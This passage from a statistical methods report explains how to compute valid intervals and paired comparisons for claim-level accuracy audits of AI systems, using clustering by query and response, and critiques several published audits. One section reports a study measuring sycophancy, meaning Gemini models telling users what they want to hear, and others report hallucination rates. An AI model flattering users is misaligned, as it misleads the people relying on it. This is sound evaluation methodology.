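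Failing the clustered test does not show that accuracy is below 78%. A system with a true accuracy of 85% would pass a 20-query audit only about 40% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the auditor needs about 197 effective claims, which means 81 queries with ten claims each or 111 queries with three claims each.

Errors by an automatic checker move the threshold itself. If the checker rejects a share TPR of wrong claims and a share FPR of correct ones, Feng and colleagues convert a tolerated error rate α into a tolerated rejection rate:

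α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

If a checker rejects 90% of wrong claims (TPR) and 10% of correct ones (FPR), a tolerated error rate of 22% becomes a tolerated rejection rate of 27.6%. The auditor estimates TPR and FPR from human checks, so the test needs a further allowance for error in those estimates. With 1,000 automatic checks and human checks of 20 wrong and 80 correct claims, a system passes Feng and colleagues' test only if the checker rejects fewer than 22.1% of its claims. Most of the gap between 27.6% and 22.1% comes from having only 100 human checks.

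Their guarantee assumes independent samples, with one verdict per response. If the 1,000 claims came from 100 responses with a design effect of 4.1, the cut-off would fall to 20.8%, even if the human checks were all independent.

### A second system on the same queries

The company now tests system B on the same 20 queries, again checking ten claims per response. B makes no errors on the ten queries where A made none. On the others, the errors are:

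| | | | | | | | | | | | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 30 |
| System B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Difference | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |

B is 90% correct, and its own clustered test against 78% gives a p-value below 0.01. But one system passing a threshold and another failing it is not a test of the difference between them. That needs a standard error for the five-point gap, and the three obvious ways of calculating one give very different answers:

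| Test of the five-point difference | Standard error (points) | Statistic | p, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, all claims independent | 3.3 | z = 1.5 | 0.13 |
| Unpaired, clustered by query | 6.3 | t = 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Paired by query | 1.7 | t = 2.9 | 0.008 |

Both unpaired tests combine the two systems' standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). The paired test subtracts B's errors from A's on each query and runs an ordinary t-test on the 20 differences. Its 95% interval for B's advantage is 1.4 to 8.6 points.

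Only the paired test fits this design. Both systems answered the same queries, so a difference in query difficulty cannot explain the gap. The second test would be right if each system had answered its own random sample of 20 queries, because one system might then have drawn easier ones.

The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The variance of the difference is 26.6 + 13.7 − 37.4 = 2.9 squared percentage points, so the standard error is 1.7 percentage points. The naive test omits both the covariance within responses, which raises each system's variance, and the covariance between the two systems, which tend to do badly on the same queries. The covariance between systems is subtracted, so if it is large enough, the correct standard error is smaller than the naive one.

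*Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) simulates neuroscience experiments in which each cluster contains both conditions. If clusters differ only in their baseline, a test that ignores clustering loses power, by about 25% in one small design. But if the treatment effect also varies between clusters, the same test can produce false positives 20% to 50% of the time instead of 5%. An audit that ignores which facts came from the same query could therefore miss a real improvement or report a false one.

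### Why the pairs are queries

A's third claim about a botanist may be a birthplace and B's third claim a book title, so the claims can't be sensibly matched. The two responses do share the query, including how obscure its subject is and how good the available sources are.

Miller gives a formula for paired, clustered data. Let d be the difference between the two systems' scores on one item, d̄ the average difference, and n the number of items per system:

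SE = (1/n) × √(Σ over clusters of Σᵢ Σⱼ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄))

Miller wrote the formula for benchmarks on which both models answer identical questions, but it also works when the two systems' claims don't correspond one to one. Within a cluster, the double sum is the square of the total deviation, so it depends only on how many claims each system got right on that query. An auditor who checks ten claims from each system on a query can pair them in any order and get the same standard error. For the invented audit, the formula gives a standard error of √11/200, or 1.66 points. Multiplying by √(20/19), the small-sample correction, gives the 1.70 points used to compute the t of 2.9.

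Matching claims in an arbitrary order and running a paired test on 200 separate differences would be wrong, because the result would depend on the order.

If the query has several responses from each system, the auditor should average them before subtracting, because the differences between individual pairs of responses are clustered. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) compared two ways of giving models feedback on 36 programming tasks, with 13 repetitions of each. The design effect for the paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. The researchers had originally planned the study by counting pairs, but concluded that its power depended on the 36 tasks.

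### How much pairing can help

The invented example favors the paired test because A's and B's error counts have a correlation of 0.98 across queries. At a correlation of 0.5, the paired standard error would be 4.6 points, larger than the naive 3.3 but smaller than the unpaired 6.3. The paired test is more sensitive than the naive one only if the correlation is above about 0.77.

A correlation of 0.98 is also hard to reach with ten claims per response. Suppose A and B had the same underlying accuracy on every query, apart from B's constant advantage, but their individual mistakes were unrelated. Chance alone would then give the measured differences a standard deviation of about 12.5 points, compared with 7.6 in the example. The correlation would be about 0.85, the standard error 2.8 points and t about 1.8, which is not significant. The example is plausible if B is an update of A that repeats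 most of A's claims and corrects a few. Two unrelated systems would probably need more queries to detect the same difference.

Wang measured how closely models' scores on the same questions vary together, using many benchmarks with one score per question. As a rule of thumb, the variance of the paired difference was about the same as the variance of one model's scores, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 for models of similar accuracy. This correlation reflects random variation in single answers, so averages over several claims or responses may correlate more strongly.

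The t-test also relies on only seven queries, because the other 13 differences are zero. A sign-flip test is a useful check. If the systems were equally good, each nonzero difference would be as likely to favour A as B, and the chance that all seven would favour the same system is 2/2⁷, or 0.016. All seven favour B, so the improvement still looks real, though the evidence is somewhat weaker than the t-test suggests.

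### When the two systems produce different numbers of claims

For response-weighted accuracy, the auditor can still subtract one accuracy from the other on each query. For claim-weighted accuracy, or any more complicated score, resampling whole queries is easier.

In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of splitting medical answers for fact-checking. One split 276 answers into 5,755 single facts, and the other split the same answers into 2,524 "snippets" of related clauses. They used a cluster bootstrap that drew whole answers, each with all its facts and snippets, and calculated the difference between the two scores in each of 10,000 resamples.

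Their score was F1 on false claims, which balances the share of false claims caught against false alarms. With GPT-5.4 as the checker, F1 rose from 0.32 for facts to 0.43 for snippets, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. Iqbal and colleagues note that this kind of resampling tends to narrow the intervals because errors common to both methods cancel within each draw. Resampling the facts and snippets separately would lose that benefit.

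For two systems, each draw should pick 20 queries and take both systems' responses to them.

### When a design effect corrects in the wrong direction

*Who Gets Named* put 120 prompts to four models, five times each, asking for recommendations of estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers. It recorded whether each of the 2,400 responses named an individual person. Responses to the same prompt were alike, with a design effect of 5.9. Applying a design effect to comparisons between models would be a mistake and, according to the paper, "would correct in the wrong direction". All four models answered every prompt, so the difficulty of a prompt cancels when one model's rate is subtracted from another's.

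It instead shuffled the outcomes among the 20 responses to each prompt, 20,000 times, and checked how often the models differed as much as in the real data. Grok 4.5 named someone in 38.0% of responses and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.3%, and shuffling almost never produced differences this large. In a second test, which also compared models within prompts, Grok did not differ significantly from Perplexity Sonar Pro, which named someone in 34.0% of responses (p = 0.07).

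Shuffling assumes that if two models do not differ overall, they do not differ on any single prompt. If Grok is better on some prompts and Perplexity on others, five responses from one model to the same prompt are still clustered, and the false positives that Aarts and colleagues describe can return. To generalise to new prompts, it is safer to calculate one difference between the models for each prompt and test those differences. The gap between Grok and Gemini is so large that the choice of method is unlikely to matter.

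The same study also shows when the design effect is needed. For nine prompts with exact translations, models named someone in 36.7% of responses in English but 15.6% in the local language. Treating the 360 responses as independent gives p = 0.000007. Each prompt was in only one language, so prompt clustering inflates the variance of this comparison. Applying the design effect raises the p-value to 0.074, and a sign-flip test on the nine pairs gives 0.095.

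### Three models that a benchmark could not separate

*DiagnosticIQ*, the industrial maintenance benchmark, calls its three leading models inseparable. The ρ of about 0.90 it reports among questions based on the same rule describes one model's scores. Even when ρ is large for each model, a comparison between models can still be precise if they fail on the same rules.

The researchers tested paired differences between models. For the top two, a t-test on the differences for 116 rules gave t = 0.66 and p = 0.51. Treating all 5,180 questions as independent gave p = 0.15, so the difference was not significant even in the naive test.

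Models described as "inseparable" may still differ. Claude Opus 4.6 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.86 points when every rule counted equally. If these were the two models in the test, the standard error was about 1.3 points and the interval for the lead runs from about −1.7 to 3.4. The test could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

The ρ of 0.90 looks too high. At 75% accuracy, it would mean that accuracy had a standard deviation of about 41 points across rules and that models got most rules entirely right or entirely wrong. The observed standard deviation averaged 22 points, and a model's accuracy on a rule was exactly 0% or 100% in only 7% of cases. Confidence intervals calculated from rule-level results were 3.2 times as wide as the naive ones, which implies a design effect of about 10 and a ρ of about 0.2. The effective sample size would then be around 500, not the 130 that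 the benchmark reports.

An appendix to *DiagnosticIQ* also ranks the models by Elo, a rating based on head-to-head wins, and gives Claude Opus 4.6 "a clean lead". That analysis resampled questions instead of rules, so its intervals are too narrow, as the paper's main text states.

### More than two systems

Testing more pairs produces more false positives. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. On real results from six small models, 5 of 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 did afterwards. The Holm correction is slightly less strict and equally valid, and *evalci*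 (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies it to every pair automatically.

A hierarchical model can compare several systems at once, but it has to account for the pairing of answers by question. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a model with a random effect for each subject but none for each question, and got a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two systems. Adding the question effect reduced the standard error to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the paired test.

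For an audit of claims, the log-odds model needs a term for the system, a query effect that all systems share, and a separate effect for each response. Omitting the query effect loses the benefit of pairing. If the response effect is omitted, the model treats claims from the same response as independent after adjusting for the query's difficulty, which makes false positives more common.

### Planning a comparison

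The number of queries depends on how much the difference in accuracy varies from query to query. If s is the standard deviation of those differences and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, an 80% chance of detecting it at the two-sided 5% level requires about

G = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/δ²

This is Miller's sample-size formula with the query as the unit. The next table gives rounded results based on the spread of accuracies for A and B, with ten claims per response. The correlation is between the two systems' accuracies across queries.

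| Difference to detect | Correlation 0.98 | Correlation 0.85 | Correlation 0.5 | Different queries for each system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 18 | 50 | 130 | 250 each |
| 3 points | 50 | 140 | 370 | 700 each |
| 2 points | 110 | 310 | 830 | 1,600 each |

With fewer than about 30 queries, the auditor should add two or three more to allow for the t-distribution. The correlation between the two systems matters enough to justify a pilot with both, because the auditor cannot estimate it from a pilot with only one.

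Checking more claims per response helps a comparison more than it helps a single audit, because pairing removes much of the variation between queries but not the chance variation from checking only a few claims. If B has the same advantage on every query and mistakes are otherwise unrelated, doubling the number of claims per response helps as much as doubling the number of queries. The best number of claims therefore depends on the ρ of the differences, which is usually lower than either system's own ρ.

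Averaging several responses to each query also reduces chance variation. For models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, a difference must be 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one, according to Wang. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers reduces the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

If the number of queries is already fixed, the same formula gives the smallest difference the audit can reliably detect, which is 2.8 standard errors. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) calculated this for two methods of answering questions about videos. Of 200 questions, 18 were answered correctly only by the first method and 17 only by the second. Only those 35 questions help show which method is better. The smallest detectable difference was 8.3 points, and the paper concludes that a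 finding of "no significant difference" at that sample size establishes very little. In the invented data, the smallest detectable difference between A and B is 4.8 points, but it would be about 13 points if their accuracies had a correlation of 0.5.

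## Judging a published audit

Most audits publish a percentage without the claim-by-claim results. A reader can still estimate how wide the interval should be, in four steps:

1. Find the number of queries, responses and claims behind each percentage.
2. Find out whether the interval, if there is one, treats claims, responses or queries as independent.
3. Find out how the auditor chose the queries and the claims.
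4. Recalculate the interval, trying several values of ρ if the audit doesn't give one.

### What an error bar might mean

AI developers often leave their error bars unlabelled and usually extend them one standard error each way, according to Arawjo in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. A bar of that length covers the true value only about 68% of the time.

A reader who knows the number of claims can often work out what an unlabelled bar means by calculating the naive standard error and comparing. For the invented audit, the possibilities are:

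| Published figure | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| 85% ± 2.5 | One standard error, claims treated as independent |
| 85% ± 4.9 | 95% interval, claims treated as independent |
| 85% ± 5.2 | One standard error, clustered by response |
| 85% ± 10.8 | 95% interval, clustered by response |

If the auditor rounds to "85% ± 5", the 5 could be either the half-width of a naive 95% interval or one clustered standard error. In the second case, the correct 95% margin is about twice the published one.

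An error bar's label doesn't always give enough information to interpret the bar. Arawjo quotes one from Anthropic, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and points out that it gives neither the type of bar nor the confidence level. Taken literally, the label also means that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem but not the problems. Such a bar would suit a claim about a fixed set of problems but would be too short for a claim about similar problems in general.

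### Recalculating without the claims

If an audit gives only its counts, the reader can calculate the margin for a range of values of ρ. For 20 queries with ten claims each and 85% accuracy:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 200 | 4.9 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 138 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 6.8 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 54 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 11.6 |

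The reader can also calculate how large ρ would have to be to overturn the audit's conclusion. If the auditor claims that accuracy is above 78%, the margin of error has to stay below seven points to support the claim. That requires a design effect below 2.0, and so a ρ below about 0.11. Earlier in this report, the rough estimates of ρ for long answers were 0.17 and 0.32, so the claim is doubtful even though nobody outside the audit knows its actual ρ.

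Some audits publish the accuracy of each response, in a table or a chart. Then the reader can recover ρ. Let s be the standard deviation of those accuracies, p the average accuracy, and h the average of one divided by the number of claims in each response. Then

ρ ≈ (s²/(p(1 − p)) − h)/(1 − h)

In the invented audit, s is 0.231 and h is 0.1, which gives a ρ of 0.35, close to the 0.34 from analysis of variance. Readers can calculate the interval for response-weighted accuracy from s alone, but ρ helps them judge a similar audit that published less.

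### DeepTRACE

In *DeepTRACE* (ICLR 2026), Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues audited AI search engines and deep research agents. They asked 303 questions, split the answers into statements, and had a language model check each statement against the sources the system listed. The average number of statements per answer ranged from 10.5 for Bing's search mode to 141.6 for GPT-5's deep research mode.

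The published results include no intervals, standard errors or significance tests. They also include no explanation of whether a figure such as "12.5% of statements unsupported" is the share of all statements pooled together or the average of each answer's share.

The number of answers is also unclear. The text gives 2,727, which is 303 questions times nine systems, but the results cover eleven systems or modes. Of the 303 questions, 168 were about public debates, so each system's share of one-sided answers to them should be a whole number divided by 168. The published share for GPT-5's deep research is 54.67%, but 91 out of 168 is 54.17% and 92 out of 168 is 54.76%. Among totals up to 168, only 75 and 150 can give 54.67%, so some answers are probably missing from that figure.

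With an upper limit of 303 queries, GPT-5's deep research produced at most about 37,500 relevant statements, of which 12.5% were unsupported. Treating the statements as independent gives a margin of 0.3 points. If answers are of equal length, values of ρ from 0.05 to 0.5 give margins of 0.9 to 2.6 points. These are up to eight times the naive margin but still small compared with the gaps between systems. Among the search engines, 23.1% of Bing's statements and 47.0% of GPT-4.5's were unsupported, a difference that remains clear even at a ρ of 0.5.

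Smaller differences are more likely to lose significance once clustering is taken into account. In search mode, 82.0% of Perplexity's statements and 79.3% of Bing's were relevant to the question. If statements were independent, the p-value for that difference would be 0.002. In an unpaired comparison clustered by answer, the difference stops being significant once ρ exceeds about 0.12. All the systems answered the same questions, so a paired test might still find a significant difference, but it requires results for each question.

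The questions may also form clusters. Participants in an earlier study contributed the 135 questions that were not about debates, and each may have supplied several. Some debate questions share a topic, such as "why should we ban bottled water?" and its counterpart asking why we should not. An interval for questions of this kind should treat each participant or debate topic as a cluster.

Other discrepancies are larger than these margins. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text. For Perplexity's deep research, 97.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source, yet 58.0% of citations pointed to a source that supported the statement. These figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the accurate citations were attached to statements classed as irrelevant.

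### OpenAI's hallucination rates

In August 2026, OpenAI published a claim-level audit in the system card (a safety report released with a model) for an update to GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6*, 2026). The audit covers three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations in which users had flagged errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI used a language model with web access to look for errors, then calculated the share of claims with an error and the share of responses with at least one error.

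The larger model, Sol, made about 60% fewer errors than its predecessor on all three sets, an improvement that OpenAI calls statistically significant. The smaller model, Luna, made over 60% fewer on the high-stakes set and about 30% fewer on the other two. The text omits the number of prompts, responses and claims, and the method used to test significance.

Without the counts, a reader can't calculate an interval, but can estimate how much too narrow a naive one would be. OpenAI's earlier chart for four older models shows 5.9 to 7.7 correct claims per response, which implies 6.5 to 8.8 claims per response in total. If the new responses contain a similar number of claims, values of ρ from 0.05 to 0.5 would make a naive interval too narrow by a factor of 1.1 to 2.2.

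The reader can also estimate how many prompts the conclusion would need. If the older model gets 10% of claims wrong, each response has eight claims, and ρ is 0.5, an unpaired test would need about 160 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 60% reduction in the error rate. For a 30% reduction, it would need about 760 per model. Pairing by prompt would probably lower both numbers. A fairly modest prompt set could therefore support the claim about Sol, but the strength of the evidence for Luna's smaller gains depends much more on how many prompts OpenAI used.

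A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported whether each response to a user-flagged conversation contained any error. Because each response gets a single mark, its claims can no longer inflate the sample size. But the interval still depends on the number of conversations, which the text omits.

The launch announcement for the same model gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. OpenAI changed the figure to 2% within hours and later changed it back (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, complained that the system card did not even include the number of test items. A rate of 4.2% could be 5 errors in 119 items (Wilson interval 1.8% to 9.5%) or 42 in 1,000 (3.1% to 5.6%).

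OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the model version, the setup and the run. But the older model's rate also fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, then returned to exactly 12.2%. That looks more like a change in how OpenAI ran or scored the test than like chance, and a sampling interval doesn't cover such changes.

### An audit that measured its own clustering

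*The Granularity Gap* is unusual because its author, Patrick Keough, calculated how much clustering affected his results. He tested eight Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered 350 prompts under three conditions: no added instructions, a short instruction to put truth before agreement, and a longer reasoning procedure. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, one of the eight, was also the main judge and scored responses from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic).

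That design has 8,400 combinations, but the audit has 8,830 responses because Keough ran some more than once. The statistical tests treated all 8,830 as independent. Responses to the same prompt had a ρ of 0.171, and there were about 25 per prompt, so the design effect was 5.15 and the effective sample size was about 1,716. By his calculation, the published intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow.

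The main results still hold. Without added instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 models to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. The published interval for the 0.74-point rise was 0.64 to 0.85. Making it 2.3 times as wide gives roughly 0.50 to 0.98, still far from zero. A test that ranked the three generations within each prompt also found a clear difference.

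A weaker result looks less secure. Keough tested whether the judge favoured its own generation and found that the judge scored that generation 0.057 points *more* sycophantic (p = 0.01). If the standard error were 2.3 times as large, the p-value would be about 0.26.

The factor of 2.3 is only a rough guide to these comparisons, however, because it applies to an average over all the responses. An average for Gemini 2.5 in one condition has only about three responses per prompt. With the same ρ, its interval would be just 1.2 times too narrow, though ρ could be higher within a single condition. Every generation also answered the same prompts, so generations should be compared within prompts, as in *Who Gets Named*.

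### When the conclusion changes

Clustering made much less difference in a study of research proposals. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 200 groups of related papers and asked each model for one proposal per group, including a result that would prove the proposal wrong. A judge model compared every pair of proposals within each group, 1,200 pairs in all, and the researchers converted the wins and losses into a score for each model.

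Resampling the 200 groups instead of the 1,200 comparisons widened the four models' intervals by 11% to 27%. Each group had only six comparisons. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples. The closest two models were 0.52 apart, and the wider intervals extended about 0.15 each way.

Correcting for clustering divides the test statistic by the square root of the design effect, so a result that was only just significant may no longer be. If the intervals should be 27% wider, the design effect is about 1.6, and a result needs a naive p-value below about 0.013 to remain significant at the 5% level. With a design effect of 4, it needs one below about 0.0001. The first conclusions to check are therefore narrow passes against a threshold and small leads between neighbours in a ranking. A comparison on shared queries needs the design effect of the paired differences. The correction may still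 not change the conclusion, as in *DiagnosticIQ*, where the leading models did not differ significantly with or without it.

Even when a large effect remains significant after correcting for clustering, the correction matters to anyone who needs the effect's size to make a decision. For example, an improvement with a corrected interval of 0.50 to 0.98 points is known less precisely than an uncorrected interval of 0.64 to 0.85 would suggest, although both intervals exclude zero.

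### Problems that a wider interval doesn't fix

Even a correct interval doesn't show that the queries were typical or the checker unbiased.

OpenAI warns that its user-flagged conversations do not represent ordinary use. Testing on such conversations can also favour a new model over an old one. Suppose each model always fails on the same 15% of queries, and the correlation between the two models' failures is 0.5. If the test contains only queries that the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one scores about 42%, although they are equally accurate overall. Adding more flagged conversations would narrow the interval around this misleading gap.

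Keough's prompts also aren't a sample of real queries. He prepared ten examples for each of seven categories and had Claude write the rest. The prompts may share quirks of wording, so no calculation from the 350 prompts can show how Gemini responds to ordinary users.

Checker bias is also hard to judge from what audits publish. In *DeepTRACE*, the automatic checks correlated at 0.62 with human labels on 100 examples. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call that moderate agreement, but a correlation doesn't show whether the checker was too strict or too lenient. They also couldn't retrieve about 15% of the web pages, so a statement whose only support was behind a paywall would count as unsupported. They checked only whether the listed sources supported the answers, not whether the answers were true.

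The main judge in *The Granularity Gap*, a Gemini model, also received the lowest average sycophancy score of the eight models. DeepSeek V3, a model from another company, scored a subset of responses 0.34 points lower on average than the Gemini judge, which is some evidence that the Gemini judge was not lenient. The human evidence is weaker because the five raters included Keough and members of his family.

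In the study of research proposals, the order of presentation was a bigger threat to the ranking than clustering. In 250 of the 1,200 comparisons, the judge changed its verdict when the proposals swapped places, or called at least one of the two rounds a tie. Wang and colleagues left these cases out of the main ranking. Counting them all as ties didn't change the ranking, but awarding every one to the lower-ranked model reversed the order of the top two models and of the bottom two.

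### What an audit should report

- The number of queries, responses, extracted claims and checked claims for each system, including failed responses and those without claims.
- The source of the queries, and the rules for choosing queries and claims.
- The model version and settings, the extractor and the checker.
- Whether accuracy is claim-weighted or response-weighted.
- A labelled 95% interval, with the method and the cluster behind it, and paired intervals for comparisons on the same queries.
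- The value of ρ, or the spread of accuracy across responses.
- The number of claims that people rechecked, how the auditor chose them, and how often the checker wrongly accepted or rejected a claim.
- The reason for any later change to a published figure.
- A file with one row per claim, giving the query, the response and the verdict. If the text is confidential, anonymous labels are enough to recalculate every interval.
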